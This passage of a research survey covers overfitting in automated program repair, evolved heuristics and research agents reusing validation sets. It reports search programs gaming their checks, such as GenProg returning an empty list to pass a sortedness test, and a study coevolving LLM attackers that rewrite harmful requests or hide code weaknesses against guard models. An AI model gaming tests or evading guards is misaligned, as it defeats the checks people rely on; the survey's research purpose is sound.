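Checking patches by hand takes expert work. Also in 2015, Smith, Barr and colleagues, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, measured overfitting automatically by giving each program two independent test suites. They used 998 faulty student submissions for six small C programs assigned as homework in an introductory course. For each program, the instructor had written one suite of six to nine tests from the assignment text. Smith and colleagues produced the other suite mainly by running KLEE, a tool that generates inputs to reach a program's different branches, on the instructor's own solution.

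In their main experiment, Smith and colleagues used the instructor's tests to guide the repair and held out the KLEE tests to score the patches. They tried to repair 778 faulty versions, using 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the instructor's tests, with 20 random seeds for each combination. This took 62,240 attempts each with GenProg and TrpAutoRepair, which tries random single edits instead of evolving patches. For 60% of the faulty versions, GenProg found at least one patch that passed all the tests it was given. TrpAutoRepair did so for 57%.

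The median patch from each tool passed only 75% of the held-out tests. The mean was 69% for GenProg and 72% for TrpAutoRepair. If a program passed most of its tests before the repair, the patch was about as likely to break held-out tests as to fix them. Patches passed more of the held-out tests when the tools were given more of the instructor's tests.

The source of the tests also mattered. The patches overfitted much more when Smith and colleagues swapped the suites, using the KLEE tests to guide the repair and the instructor's tests to evaluate it. In one of their examples, a student's program for finding the median of three numbers gave no answer when the third number was the median and the first was the largest, as in (2, 0, 1). It passed five of the six KLEE tests and six of the seven instructor's tests.

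One of GenProg's patches for this program added a rule that returns the third number whenever the second is smaller than the first. The rule is right for (2, 0, 1), the only KLEE test where the second number is smaller than the first, so the patched program passed all six KLEE tests. But it returns 8 for (6, 2, 8) and 2 for (8, 6, 2), and the median of both is 6. The patched program passed five of the instructor's seven tests, one fewer than before the repair.

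The students' own final versions also did worse on the held-out tests, and Smith and colleagues found no significant difference between them and the tools' patches. The students could read the assignment, but the grading system showed them only how many tests they had passed, which is about as much information as GenProg gets from a score. Their results suggest that the drop was not unique to automated search, so they serve the same purpose as a reference attack in red-teaming.

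Smith and colleagues also tried combining at least three patches for the same bug by vote, in case different patches made different mistakes. Voting did not significantly improve GenProg's results because its patches were too similar. Le, Thung and colleagues later found that overfitting also occurs in repair tools that construct patches by analyzing the program's meaning rather than by trying random edits.

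### Deleting code that the tests do not need

Deleting code did a lot of damage in GenProg's patches, but it can improve programs evolved from scratch. In *Improving Generalization of Evolved Programs through Automatic Simplification*, Helmuth, McPhee and colleagues (2017) studied about 900 programs evolved for 24 introductory programming exercises. All of the programs passed all their training cases, but only 65% also passed all the unseen cases.

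Their method removes a few random pieces of a program and runs the shorter version on the training cases. If the error on every case is unchanged, it keeps the shorter version. Otherwise, it restores the previous one. It repeats this 10,000 times. This simplification happens once, after the search has ended, unlike parsimony pressure, which affects which programs survive during the search.

Simplification cut most programs to half their size or less and raised the share that passed all the unseen cases from 65% to 76%. About a third of the programs that had failed on unseen cases passed once simplified, and only a little over 1% of those that had already passed began to fail. Helmuth and colleagues tried five ways of removing code, and all gave similar results.

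Simplification removes code that makes no difference on the training cases but may cause errors on other inputs. Suppose a program that counts odd numbers adds one to its answer whenever the list has more than 60 entries, and no training list is that long. Removing this instruction leaves the training errors unchanged and corrects the answer for longer lists. Simplification cannot remove code that a program needs to get a training case right, because the error on that case would change.

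GenProg has its own clean-up step, which drops any edits that a patch does not need to pass the tests. Smith and colleagues compared patches with and without this step and found no significant difference on the held-out tests. One likely reason is that the step only shortens the patch and leaves the rest of the program alone. But applying Helmuth's method to the whole program would be dangerous. Code that the tests don't need is mostly left over from random changes in an evolved program, but in libtiff people wrote that code for a purpose, and it included the overflow check.

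### Memorizing the cases or exploiting the test

The faulty median program and the libtiff patches that failed their own tests both received perfect scores, but catching them requires different checks. The median program had a rule that happened to work on the KLEE cases. Memorizing individual answers is the extreme form of the same problem. In both forms, the test correctly compares the program's answer with the right one, so new cases will reveal the mistake. The patched median program is wrong on two of the six possible orders of three different numbers, so on ten new random triples it would make at least one mistake about 98% of the time.

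A program can also exploit a flaw in the test. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who work with evolutionary search, describes how MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which passed because it has no numbers out of order.

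A different test, such as one that compares the output with the correctly sorted list, would expose this program. New lists would not, since it would get a perfect score on any number of them. Its generalization gap is zero, although it sorts nothing. Simplification would not help either, because returning an empty list is already about as simple as a program can be. The libtiff scripts that checked only the exit code had the same kind of flaw, and running them on new images would not have fixed it.

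The repair that deleted the overflow check falls between these two cases. The tests it passed were correct but incomplete, and an input that caused a real overflow would have revealed the problem. But more tests from the same developers might well have lacked such an input, so a fresh sample has to cover situations that the original tests left out.

In an evolved attack on a language model, the goals correspond to the lists and the judge to the rule that checks their order. Testing the attack on new goals with the same judge therefore doesn't reveal whether it exploits the judge's mistakes.

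## Tests that evolve together with the programs

Randomly drawn tests may take a long time to hit a case that a faulty program gets wrong. Coevolution searches for such cases by evolving a population of tests alongside the programs and rewarding each test for the programs that fail it.

### Hillis's sorting networks

In *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, Hillis (1990) used this idea to design sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons that puts numbers in order. Each comparison swaps the numbers in two positions if they are in the wrong order. Three comparisons are enough for three numbers: positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again. They turn 3, 2, 1 into 2, 3, 1, then 2, 1, 3, and finally 1, 2, 3.

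The goal is to use as few comparisons as possible. For 16 numbers, Bose and Nelson found a network with 65 comparisons in 1962 and conjectured that it was the best possible. Others found networks with 63 in 1964 and 62 in 1969. Later that year, Green found one with 60, which was still the best known when Hillis wrote.

A network that correctly sorts every sequence of zeros and ones will sort any numbers, so 2¹⁶ = 65,536 tests can fully check a 16-number network. During the search, Hillis estimated each network's success rate from a random sample of tests. He placed 65,536 networks on a grid, let the better half reproduce in each generation, and paired networks with near neighbors. Every network started with the same 32 comparisons, which most of the best known networks share. Networks could have between 60 and 120 comparisons, so the search could go through longer networks before reaching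 a short one.

After runs of up to 5,000 generations, the best network had 65 comparisons. Hillis noticed that the runs got stuck on reasonable but imperfect networks. Also, after the first few generations nearly all the networks passed most of the tests, so the scores barely distinguished between them.

He then added a second population, which he called parasites. Each parasite was a set of 10 to 20 test inputs that shared a grid location with one network. Its score was the number of those inputs that the network failed to sort. Parasites also reproduced with crossover and mutation. The best network from these runs had 61 comparisons, one more than Green's.

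Some of the improvement from 65 to 61 may have come simply from changing the tests rather than from evolving them. Hillis doesn't say whether he drew a new random sample in each generation of the first experiment. He also tried tests that changed over time or across the grid without evolving, but he reported no results for them.

### Why evolving tests make memorizing less useful

Suppose someone drops the last comparison from the three-number network. The shorter network sorts seven of the eight sequences of zeros and ones and fails only on 1, 1, 0. If a fixed test set omits that sequence, the faulty network gets a perfect score and looks like an improvement. In an evolving test population, only 1, 1, 0 scores against this network, so it spreads and the network loses its advantage.

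The effect is larger with 16 numbers. If a network fails on 10 of the 65,536 sequences, 20 random tests will catch the flaw only about 0.3% of the time. But once a parasite contains one of those ten sequences, it outscores its neighbors and passes the sequence on. This advantage grows as more networks share the flaw.

Random sampling also keeps changing the test cases, but it chooses them regardless of which ones the programs fail. When the tests evolve, code that handles one particular case helps only while that case is common, and the case becomes rarer once most programs can handle it. If the code makes programs fail other cases, those cases start to earn fitness.

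Evolving tests together with programs only works if the computer can check the answer to each new test. It can easily check whether a list is in order, but nobody knows how strongly a new molecule binds to proteins until someone measures it, so a search on the drug data could not generate reliable new fitness cases.

### Cycles and lost signals

Programs and tests that evolve together can also get stuck in a cycle. Suppose programs pack items into boxes, and each program is good with either large or small items. Once most programs handle large items well, tests with small items score best and take over. The programs then adapt to small items and lose their skill with large ones, since no test checks it anymore. Tests with large items return, and the cycle repeats. Scores against current opponents can look good throughout, even though neither side makes lasting progress.

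Scores can also stop guiding the search, a problem researchers call disengagement. Under the usual scoring rule, described in *Co-evolutionary search in asymmetric spaces*, a program's score is proportional to the number of tests it solves, and a test's score to the number of programs that fail it. A test that no program can pass therefore gets the highest score. If such tests take over, every program scores zero and selection among programs becomes random. Likewise, if every program passes every test, all the tests score zero and selection among them becomes random.

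One remedy is to give the highest reward to tests that defeat many programs but not all. *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002) compares such tests to parasites that don't kill their hosts. The approach helped in a simple model, and experiments with sorting networks suggested that it could help on practical problems too.

An archive of old opponents helps prevent cycles. If the search also scores every program on some of the old large-item tests, a program that gets worse at handling large items will lose points. However, the archive adds computation to each evaluation, and programs can overfit to it as they can to any other fixed test set.

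### Harder problems for heuristics written by language models

Two projects from 2026 combine these ideas with language models that write heuristics, quick rules for finding good but not always perfect solutions. The main task in *RAISE* (Liu, Figalli and colleagues, 2026) was to pack items into bins as they arrive, without knowing what comes next. The score was waste, the percentage of bins used beyond a theoretical minimum.

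The search started with five lists of 5,000 items and generated 1,000 heuristics in total. Every five generations, a small evolutionary search, which did not use a language model, looked for a list on which the current best heuristic did badly. The new list's mix of item sizes had to stay within a set distance of one of the original lists. Liu and colleagues added the new list to the test set and rescored all the heuristics. They kept the earlier lists, so the growing test set also served as an archive.

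The final heuristics were tested on 300 new lists, with item sizes drawn from five kinds of distribution that differed from the original one. Average waste was 3.60% when the search used only the original five lists and 1.95% when it also looked for hard lists.

The limit on distance gave puzzling results. A version that no longer checked the distance wasted 2.01%, almost the same as the full method. A version that skipped the step of moving distant lists back to the limit wasted 5.96%, much more than with no search for hard lists at all. Liu and colleagues think the second version adapted to extreme lists at the expense of typical ones. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the first version did so well.

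A simple old rule, Best Fit, puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room. It wasted an average of about 2.10% on the same 300 lists, so the evolved heuristic was only slightly better. On the lists with 5,000 items and a bin capacity of 200, Liu and colleagues compared four distance limits:

| Method | Average waste on new distributions |
|---|---|
| Best Fit | 1.95% |
| EoH, an earlier language-model search on the five original lists | 4.78% |
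| RAISE, limit 0.001 | 2.86% |
| RAISE, limit 0.002 | 1.67% |
| RAISE, limit 0.005 | 2.02% |
| RAISE, limit 0.010 | 1.93% |

All four versions beat EoH, but only one clearly beat Best Fit, and it supplied the main results. If its limit was chosen from the four by these test scores, its advantage is partly selection bias. A heuristic evolved on a broader fixed set of 128 varied lists also did well, wasting about 2.13% across all sizes, so much of the benefit may come from variety. On scheduling and vehicle routing, RAISE and EoH differed by only about 1% or less.

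*MOSAIC* (Gungordu, Xiong and Fekri, 2026) evolves a collection of specialized heuristics instead of a single heuristic for all problems. In its main task, a heuristic plans a short round trip through a set of cities. The search sorts city maps into a grid by two structural features, and each cell keeps up to three maps and the heuristic that does best on them.

The search creates new maps by taking two heuristics and looking for maps where the first does much worse than the second, then for maps where the second does much worse. A map that is equally hard for both scores zero, which helps prevent the loss of signal that impossible tests can cause.

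The heuristics' routes were on average 9.57% longer than the best possible routes when the maps evolved and 10.24% longer when the search kept its original maps. This improvement is much smaller than the one from hard lists in RAISE. Replacing the grid with an ordinary population had a larger effect, raising the figure to 13.12%. All three figures partly rely on picking the best heuristic for each test map after seeing the results, which makes the routes look shorter than a user could expect.

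Gungordu and colleagues also compared MOSAIC with methods that evolved heuristics on 64 fixed maps. For each map, they counted the best route from each method's five top-ranked heuristics. With GPT-5-nano writing the heuristics, MOSAIC's routes were 5.03% too long with 50 cities and 10.96% too long with 200. Routes from EoH-S, the strongest fixed-map method on 50 cities, were 5.51% and 14.05% too long. MOSAIC's advantage was therefore greater with 200 cities, a size the search had not used. MOSAIC also ranked its heuristics on separate validation maps, while EoH-S used training scores, so evolving the maps may not explain the whole difference.

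### Attackers and defenders trained together

In *Peer Pressure*, Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) applied coevolution to security by training four attackers and four defenders against each other. Each was a small set of extra weights added to the same base language model. In their main experiment, an attacker hid a known type of weakness in a change to the code of a real application, and a defender reviewed the change.

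The computer built and ran the changed application, checked that it still worked, and tried an existing exploit for that weakness. The attacker's reward was

$$R = F\,(1 - q)$$

where F is 1 if the change passed all these checks and 0 otherwise, and q is the defenders' average confidence in the correct verdict. Using confidence instead of a simple vote preserves some of the signal. Two attacks that fool all four defenders would tie in a vote, but if q is 0.3 for one and 0.1 for the other, their rewards are 0.7 and 0.9. Each attacker learned from the difference between its reward and that of another attacker with the same task. There was still no signal when both attackers failed the checks, which happened at least 9% of the time.

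Every 50 rounds, the method replaced the weakest attacker and the weakest defender, each with a variant of stronger ones. The ranking used to pick the weakest also rewarded attackers and defenders for being different from the others. Without the replacement and the reward for variety, 5 of 12 runs collapsed into a trivial or single strategy, compared with 1 of 12 with the full method.

The results also show why scores against current opponents are a poor measure of progress. The attackers' success rate against the current defenders stayed at around 14% throughout training, but their success rate against the original defenders rose from 19% to 37%. The defenders' balanced accuracy against the original attackers also rose, from 62% to 89%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of harmful changes caught and the share of harmless changes approved, so guessing gives 50%.

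Pahwa and colleagues then tested the defenders on four applications not used in training. Ordinary training on labeled examples gave 59.3%, further training against a fixed attacker gave 60.8%, and coevolution gave 64.8%. On the application used in training, coevolution improved on ordinary training by 13 points, from 74.0% to 87.0%. On the unseen applications it improved by 5.5 points, less than half as much. Adding six more applications to the training raised the result on the four unseen applications to 67.6%.

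In a second experiment, the attackers rewrote harmful requests, and the defenders were guards that screened requests before they reached a target model. A fixed classifier judged the replies during training. For the final tests, Pahwa and colleagues used different judges and attacks generated outside the loop. These tests used WildGuardTest, which contains harmful and harmless requests, 320 HarmBench goals not used in training, and StrongREJECT, which gives a score from 0 to 1.

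| Test set | No guard | Guard with ordinary training | Coevolved guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest, attack success rate | 36.0% | 9.2% | 4.6% |
| HarmBench, attack success rate | 41.5% | 16.8% | 7.2% |
| StrongREJECT, score | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.19 |

The guard's gains therefore carried over to outside attacks. A second judge gave nearly the same results on WildGuardTest. Refusals of safe requests on another test rose only from 3.5% to 3.8%, so the gains didn't come from blocking much more. But coevolution started after ordinary training, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training. A single attacker and defender trained together with the same budget reached only 8.2% on WildGuardTest, which suggests that using populations mattered.

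The attackers also improved against WildGuard, a guard outside the training loop. Their success rate against it on the 320 HarmBench goals rose from 12.4% to 27.8% during training. Against the final coevolved guard, the final attackers succeeded only 9.3% of the time. Attackers from a quarter and halfway through training succeeded even less often against that guard, at 5.1% and 6.4%, so it had not lost its ability to stop earlier attacks.

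Some of the coevolved guard's advantage over WildGuard was specific to the attackers it had trained with. Those attackers succeeded about three times as often against WildGuard as against the coevolved guard, but on WildGuardTest the ratio was only about two (8.9% for WildGuard and 4.6% for the coevolved guard). The comparison is rough because the two tests used different requests and judges. The target model was Qwen3.5-9B for both training and testing, so the attackers' results don't show whether their attacks would work as well on another model.

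## Packing heuristics written by language models

Programs written by a language model might generalize better than randomly mutated ones. Online bin packing, the main task in RAISE, is a good problem for testing this because a computer can score a program by counting the bins it uses.

Each item must go into a bin before the next one arrives, and Best Fit, the usual hand-written rule, always picks the fullest bin with room. Suppose each bin holds 150 and items of size 80, 100, 40, 50 and 30 arrive in that order. The 80 and the 100 don't fit together, so they take a bin each. The 40 fits in either, and Best Fit puts it with the 100, leaving a gap of 10. The 50 then goes with the 80, leaving a gap of 20, so the 30 needs a third bin. If the 40 had gone with the 80, the 30 would have fit there too and the 50 would have fit with the 100, so two bins would have been enough.

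### Evolving the scoring function

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, applied FunSearch to this problem. The search evolved only a function that scores each bin, given the size of the new item and the room left in every bin. A fixed program then put the item in the bin with the highest score. The search started from Best Fit, which takes one line in this form: the item's size minus the room left in the bin. At each step, the language model received two earlier programs, usually good ones, and wrote a new one. A run produced about a million programs.

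They used two kinds of data. In the first, item sizes were spread evenly between 20 and 100 and the bin capacity was 150, as in four datasets from the public collection OR-Library. They scored programs on 20 lists of 120 items during the search, then chose the winner on 20 other lists of 250 items. In the second, the capacity was 100 and the sizes followed a Weibull distribution, a humped curve with about 80% of the sizes between 21 and 59. They used five lists of 5,000 items for the search and five more for validation.

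Liu, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of Heuristics*, also evolved a scoring function on five Weibull lists of 5,000 items. In their method, EoH, the language model describes the idea behind a heuristic in words and then writes the code. EoH needed only 2,000 queries to GPT-3.5.

Both groups measured the percentage of bins used beyond a theoretical minimum. On the OR-Library lists, FunSearch reduced this excess from Best Fit's 5.81% to 5.30% with 120 items, and from 4.94% to 2.47% with 1,000. The table gives Liu and colleagues' results on Weibull lists.

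| Items | Capacity | Best Fit | FunSearch | EoH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 4.87% | 3.78% | 2.24% |
| 5,000 | 100 | 4.08% | 0.80% | 0.80% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 4.09% | 0.33% | 0.61% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 4.50% | 6.75% | 2.13% |
| 5,000 | 500 | 3.91% | 1.47% | 0.78% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 3.95% | 0.74% | 0.61% |

Both evolved heuristics did far better than Best Fit on lists like those used in the search. But FunSearch's heuristic did worse than Best Fit on shorter lists with larger bins.

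### Best Fit wins on a wider benchmark

*Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025) tested five evolved heuristics on a much broader set of problems. FunSearch had evolved three of them, FS1 and FS2 on the evenly spread sizes and FSW on the Weibull sizes. The others were EoH and EoC, the latter of which Liu and colleagues had evolved as code without the descriptions in words. The five hand-written rules were Best Fit, First Fit (the earliest bin with room), Next Fit (only the newest bin stays open), Worst Fit (the emptiest bin) and Almost Worst Fit (the second emptiest).

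The benchmark had 12 datasets with 6,064 lists in total. Bin capacities ranged from 50 to 1.5 million, and the longest lists had a million items. One dataset drew its item sizes from a Weibull distribution, though with different parameters from those used in the search.

Best Fit came first overall, with an average excess of 5.85%, and was the best on ten of the 12 datasets. FS1 came second, although it was not the outright best on any dataset. EoC came fourth and was the best on the Weibull dataset. FS2 was the best on one dataset but came eighth overall, and Sim and colleagues also rank EoH eighth. FSW came last, with the highest average excess on every dataset, including the Weibull one. Its overall average of 113% means it used more than twice the minimum number of bins. It matched or beat the other nine heuristics on only one list.

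This ranking gives a dataset of ten lists the same weight as one of 3,840. Best Fit also leads when individual lists are compared. In the median dataset, it won or tied for the best result on 92% of the lists, compared with 50% for EoC and 18% for First Fit.

EoC's fourth place is surprising, because Liu and colleagues had reported that it overfits. In their tests, its excess was 3.2% on lists like those used in the search, but 25% with 10,000 items and 149% with 1,000. But the code they published opens a new bin only when no open bin has room. Any two bins then hold more than one bin's capacity between them, so the rule uses at most about twice the minimum number of bins, an excess of 100%. The two groups probably ran different versions of the heuristic or of the program around it, so the 149% is not reliable evidence of overfitting.

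### Constants that suit one scale

The published code shows why some of these heuristics travel badly. FS1 scores each bin by the gap that would remain after adding the item:

| Gap left in the bin | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 or 5 | 2 |
| 6 or 7 | 1 |
| 8 to 21 | 0.90 to 0.98 |
| 22 or more | 0.99 |

On the data used in the search, an empty bin always scores 0.99, because even the largest item leaves a gap of 50. FS1 therefore opens a new bin rather than leave a gap of 8 to 21. This makes sense when no item is smaller than 20, since such a gap would probably stay empty. In the five-item example, FS1 puts the 40 with the 80 and uses only two bins.

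If the same items are measured in units one-tenth as large, their sizes run from 200 to 1,000 and the capacity is 1,500. Best Fit makes the same choices, because it only compares bins with each other. But FS1 now gives its score of 0.99 to a gap of 100, which is too small for any item. Unless a fit is almost exact, all bins with room tie at 0.99 and the item goes into the earliest one, so FS1 behaves like First Fit. Half of the datasets in the benchmark have capacities of 2,500 or more. FS1's second place may therefore be due more to First Fit, an old rule, than to anything the search found.

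FSW depends on scale in a less obvious way. For an item of size s, a bin with room b and a capacity of c, it starts from

$$f = \frac{(c-b)^2}{s} + \left(\frac{b}{s}\right)^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{s}\right)$$

It makes this value negative unless the item fills the bin exactly, then subtracts the previous bin's value. If all sizes and the capacity grow tenfold, the first term also grows tenfold while the second hardly changes, so the second counts for less. Exact fits are also common with whole-number sizes and a capacity of 100, but rare with one of 100,000. Scale can't be the only problem, though, because FSW also came last on the Weibull dataset, where the capacity was 100.

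Sim and colleagues tried to improve the constants with a standard tuning program, using five lists per heuristic from the distribution it had evolved on. Over the whole benchmark, the average excess improved by 0.6% for FS2 and 0.9% for FSW, and got worse by 2.5% for FS1 and 1.0% for EoH. For EoC, they tried every combination of its two constants within a small range and found none better. FS1 got worse even on its own distribution, where tuning raised its excess on lists of 1,000 items from 2.47% to 5.16%, slightly worse than Best Fit.

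They suggest that the heuristics are too specialized for any tuning to help. But all the tuning lists came from the old distributions, so the experiment doesn't show whether constants tuned for a new distribution would work there.

### Specialized, but not memorized

A heuristic that does badly on new data may have memorized features of particular lists, or it may have specialized, meaning it relies on something true of its whole training distribution but not of others. Testing it on new lists from the training distribution can distinguish these explanations, because a specialized heuristic will still do well on them.

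The evolved heuristics beat Best Fit when Sim and colleagues ran them on Weibull lists of 10,000 items from the original distribution. The excess was 0.37% for FSW, 0.56% for EoH and 4.00% for Best Fit. EoH's development score corresponds to an excess of about 0.7%, and its excess on new lists of the same kind was 0.8%. This generalization gap of about 0.1 points is small compared with EoH's lead of more than 3 points over Best Fit, which points to specialization.

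Memorizing would have been difficult. Five lists of 5,000 items require 25,000 placements, and a function of a few lines whose only inputs are the current item and the bins can't easily distinguish one list from another. The number of bins could have revealed the length of the list, but *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* excluded functions that used this number explicitly, according to its supplement.

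Another experiment fits this explanation. For each heuristic, Sim and colleagues evolved 100 lists on which it beat all the others, with item sizes always between 20 and 100. (They found none for Next Fit.) FS2 came within 1% of the winner on 28% of the lists evolved for other heuristics, compared with 20% for FS1, 12% for Best Fit and almost none for FSW. So FS2 did best of all the heuristics on sizes like those it had evolved on, despite coming eighth on the benchmark.

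Whether specialization counts as overfitting depends on the intended use. FSW would use about 3.5% fewer bins than Best Fit on items that follow the original Weibull distribution, but Best Fit is the safer choice when the item distribution is unknown.

Using a language model didn't prevent overfitting. A rule that works only on Weibull sizes gets the same score as one that works everywhere, so selection doesn't favor the general rule. Romera-Paredes and colleagues compared their language model with random mutation on a mathematical problem, and the language model reached much better scores. It is clearly a stronger way to search, but they compared only scores, which doesn't show whether its programs generalize better. They also cite earlier packing heuristics from ordinary genetic programming that matched Best Fit, some of which worked on longer lists than those used in the search.

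### A simpler rule with two constants

Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, examined why the evolved heuristics beat Best Fit. They found that FS1 and FSW follow nearly the same strategy, which is to accept a very tight fit or leave a gap large enough for another item. This was fairly easy to see in FS1's code, but to find it in FSW they had to compare FSW's choices with Worst Fit's, item by item. FSW usually opens a new bin if the gap would otherwise be less than about 20, a number that appears nowhere in its code.

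The strategy works if there are few small items and the list is long. If small items are common, they can fill the gaps that the heuristic avoids. If the list is short, the items that should have filled the large gaps may never arrive. With fewer than 90 items, FS1 did worse than Best Fit even on its own distribution.

Herrmann and Pallez turned the strategy into a rule with two constants, a and b:

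1. If the item would leave a gap of at most a in some bin, put it in the bin with the tightest fit.
2. Otherwise, put it in a bin where it would leave a gap of at least b.
3. If there is no such bin, open a new one.

If several bins qualify in step 2, an older rule such as First Fit or Worst Fit chooses between them. With the best constants for the evenly spread sizes, a = 5 and b = 24, the new rule used 0.71% fewer bins than FS1. With the best constants for the Weibull sizes, a = 1 and b = 21, it used 0.12% fewer bins than FSW and 0.15% fewer than EoH. All the experiments, including the search for constants, took a few minutes on a laptop.

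The best version of the rule, with new constants for each distribution, also beat Best Fit and the evolved heuristics on the other uniform and Weibull distributions that Herrmann and Pallez tried. Their rule had an advantage in this comparison because the evolved heuristics kept their old constants. Still, the result suggests that the strategy can carry over to other distributions with few small items and long lists, and that much of the specialization is in the constants.

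### Later searches

The FunSearch and EoH developers do not appear to have replied directly to either study. Newer systems often still use a single distribution of item sizes. *GigaEvo* (2025) reports reducing FunSearch's excess on Weibull sizes from 0.68% to 0.55%. *X-evolve* (2025) keeps separate training, validation and test lists but draws them all from the same distribution. *EPOCH* (2026) evolves heuristics on a few lists of Weibull items.

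RAISE broadened the search by evolving harder lists alongside the heuristics. Another way is to evolve heuristics on several problems at once. *Multi-Task Evolution for Zero-Shot Cross-Problem Generalization Using LLMs* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did this for vehicle routing with a method called MECo. The search used four versions of the problem, each with one extra constraint, such as delivery times. The tests used larger instances of these four versions and of 12 unseen ones, most of which combined several constraints.

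| Method | Average distance, four known versions | Average distance, 12 unseen versions |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the nearest feasible customer | 23.04 | 23.69 |
| EoH | 22.14 | 23.49 |
| MECo | 21.60 | 22.11 |

EoH's lead over the simple rule shrank from 0.90 on the known versions of the problem to 0.20 on the unseen ones, while MECo's lead rose from 1.44 to 1.58. The comparison favored both evolved methods, because each could submit four heuristics and only the best one counted on each version.

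## Research agents that reuse one validation set

Developers now use language models as research agents, which write machine-learning code, train a model, check its score and try again, often hundreds of times without supervision. These scores usually all come from a single validation set. Because they guide the search, they are development scores. A trained model or a long program has much more capacity to memorize its tests than the packing heuristics had.

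### How scores give away hidden answers

Suppose a competition hides the answers to 50 yes-or-no questions and reports the accuracy of every submission. Someone submits 100 random answer sheets, keeps the ones that scored above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. The kept sheets agree with the hidden answers about 56% of the time on average. The vote adds up these small advantages, so the combined sheet gets about 80% of the hidden answers right. With 500 random sheets, it would get about 97% right, but it would still get only 50% right on new questions.

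Picking the best of the 100 sheets would have given about 68% because of the selection bias described at the start of this report. The vote does better because it uses information about the answers from all the scores.

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) describe this procedure and prove that with k submissions and n hidden answers, the inflation can grow in proportion to √(k/n), the same rate as in Gallego's worst case. In their simulation, 4,000 of the 12,000 hidden answers determined the public score, which kept improving while accuracy on the other 8,000 stayed close to 50%. The usual statistical guarantees don't apply to this procedure, because they require someone to fix all the candidates before seeing any scores.

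Their remedy, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Most random submissions then reveal almost nothing, and the inflation grows only with a power of the logarithm of k. But the Ladder still releases the exact or rounded score of each new best submission. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes a more aggressive procedure that uses these scores to overfit badly when the hidden dataset is small.

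An attack program can't submit verdicts the way a contestant submits answers, because the judge bases each verdict on the target model's reply. The program could still contain special code for individual goals.

### Benchmarks that held up better than expected

Machine-learning researchers have reused the same public test sets for years, which should badly inflate their published scores. To test this, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) repeated the original procedures for collecting two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and ran existing models on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14% on ImageNet.

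The drops in accuracy are more likely due to the new images being slightly harder than to overfitting. The models kept almost exactly the same order, and each extra point of accuracy on the old images came with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images. If researchers had tuned their models to the old test images, the models with the highest old scores should have gained less on the new ones.

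Roelofs et al. (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, reached a similar conclusion from more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle. Contestants see a public score after each submission, while a separate test set determines the final ranking. Roelofs et al. compared the public and final rankings and found "little evidence of substantial overfitting".

One explanation, suggested by Blum and Hardt, is that people are in effect running the Ladder on themselves if they use the validation set only to check whether their latest model clearly beats their previous best. Another proposed explanation is that competing models make mostly the same mistakes, so there are fewer truly different candidates than submissions. A third is that guessing hidden answers is harder when each question has many possible answers, as in ImageNet with its 1,000 classes. This would help little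 in red-teaming, where the judge's verdict is only a success or a failure.

These benchmarks also have thousands of test cases. In a photo-quality competition that Blum and Hardt analyzed, 200 teams made 1,785 valid submissions against 3,600 public test cases, and the errors in the public scores were no larger than chance would explain. Some newer benchmarks have far fewer test cases relative to the number of submissions. By 2024, the organizers of the ARC Prize, an abstract-puzzle contest, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks and acknowledged the risk of overfitting, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026).

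### Rebuilding a model from 32 tokens

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, propose that reusing a validation set does little harm because successful strategies are short. A researcher may look at hundreds of scores but often ends up with a brief list of familiar choices, such as a type of network, an optimizer and a batch size. Such a list is too short to encode the peculiarities of thousands of validation examples.

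Research agents make this idea testable, because a fresh agent knows nothing about an earlier run except what its prompt contains. Bertran and colleagues used Claude Opus in three roles:

1. An explorer tried different models for up to several hundred rounds, seeing only the validation score of each.
2. A compressor read the explorer's records and summarized the strategy behind each new best model in at most 64 or 32 tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word.
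3. A reproducer received the summary and the training data, but no validation data and none of the explorer's code. It wrote its own program and trained a model.

Each new best model was a checkpoint, and a reproduction counted as successful if its validation result was at most 5% worse, in relative terms, than the explorer's.

| Dataset | Task | Validation examples | Checkpoints reproduced from 32 tokens |
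|---|---|---|---|
| Folktables | Predict income from census data | 50,000 | 4 of 4 |
| Gene-Expr | Classify synthetic gene data | 20,000 | 4 of 4 |
| SST-2 | Judge the sentiment of a sentence | 20,000 | 4 of 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Classify small images | 5,000 | 7 of 8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Remove noise from images | 5,000 | 5 of 5 |
| ImageNet | Sort images into 1,000 classes | 25,000 | 5 of 7 |
| HH-RLHF | Predict which reply people prefer | 5,000 | 4 of 4 |
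| WikiText-103 | Predict text | 5 million tokens | 5 of 5 |

That makes 38 of 41 checkpoints, and the total was the same with 64 tokens. The explorers' validation and held-out results also stayed close on all eight datasets, so there was little overfitting to explain.

In one example, the explorer made about 30 unusual choices in training a small language model. Five reproducers working from a 16-token summary matched its held-out result. With an 8-token summary, the results were much worse because it had no room for the batch size and two details of the network.

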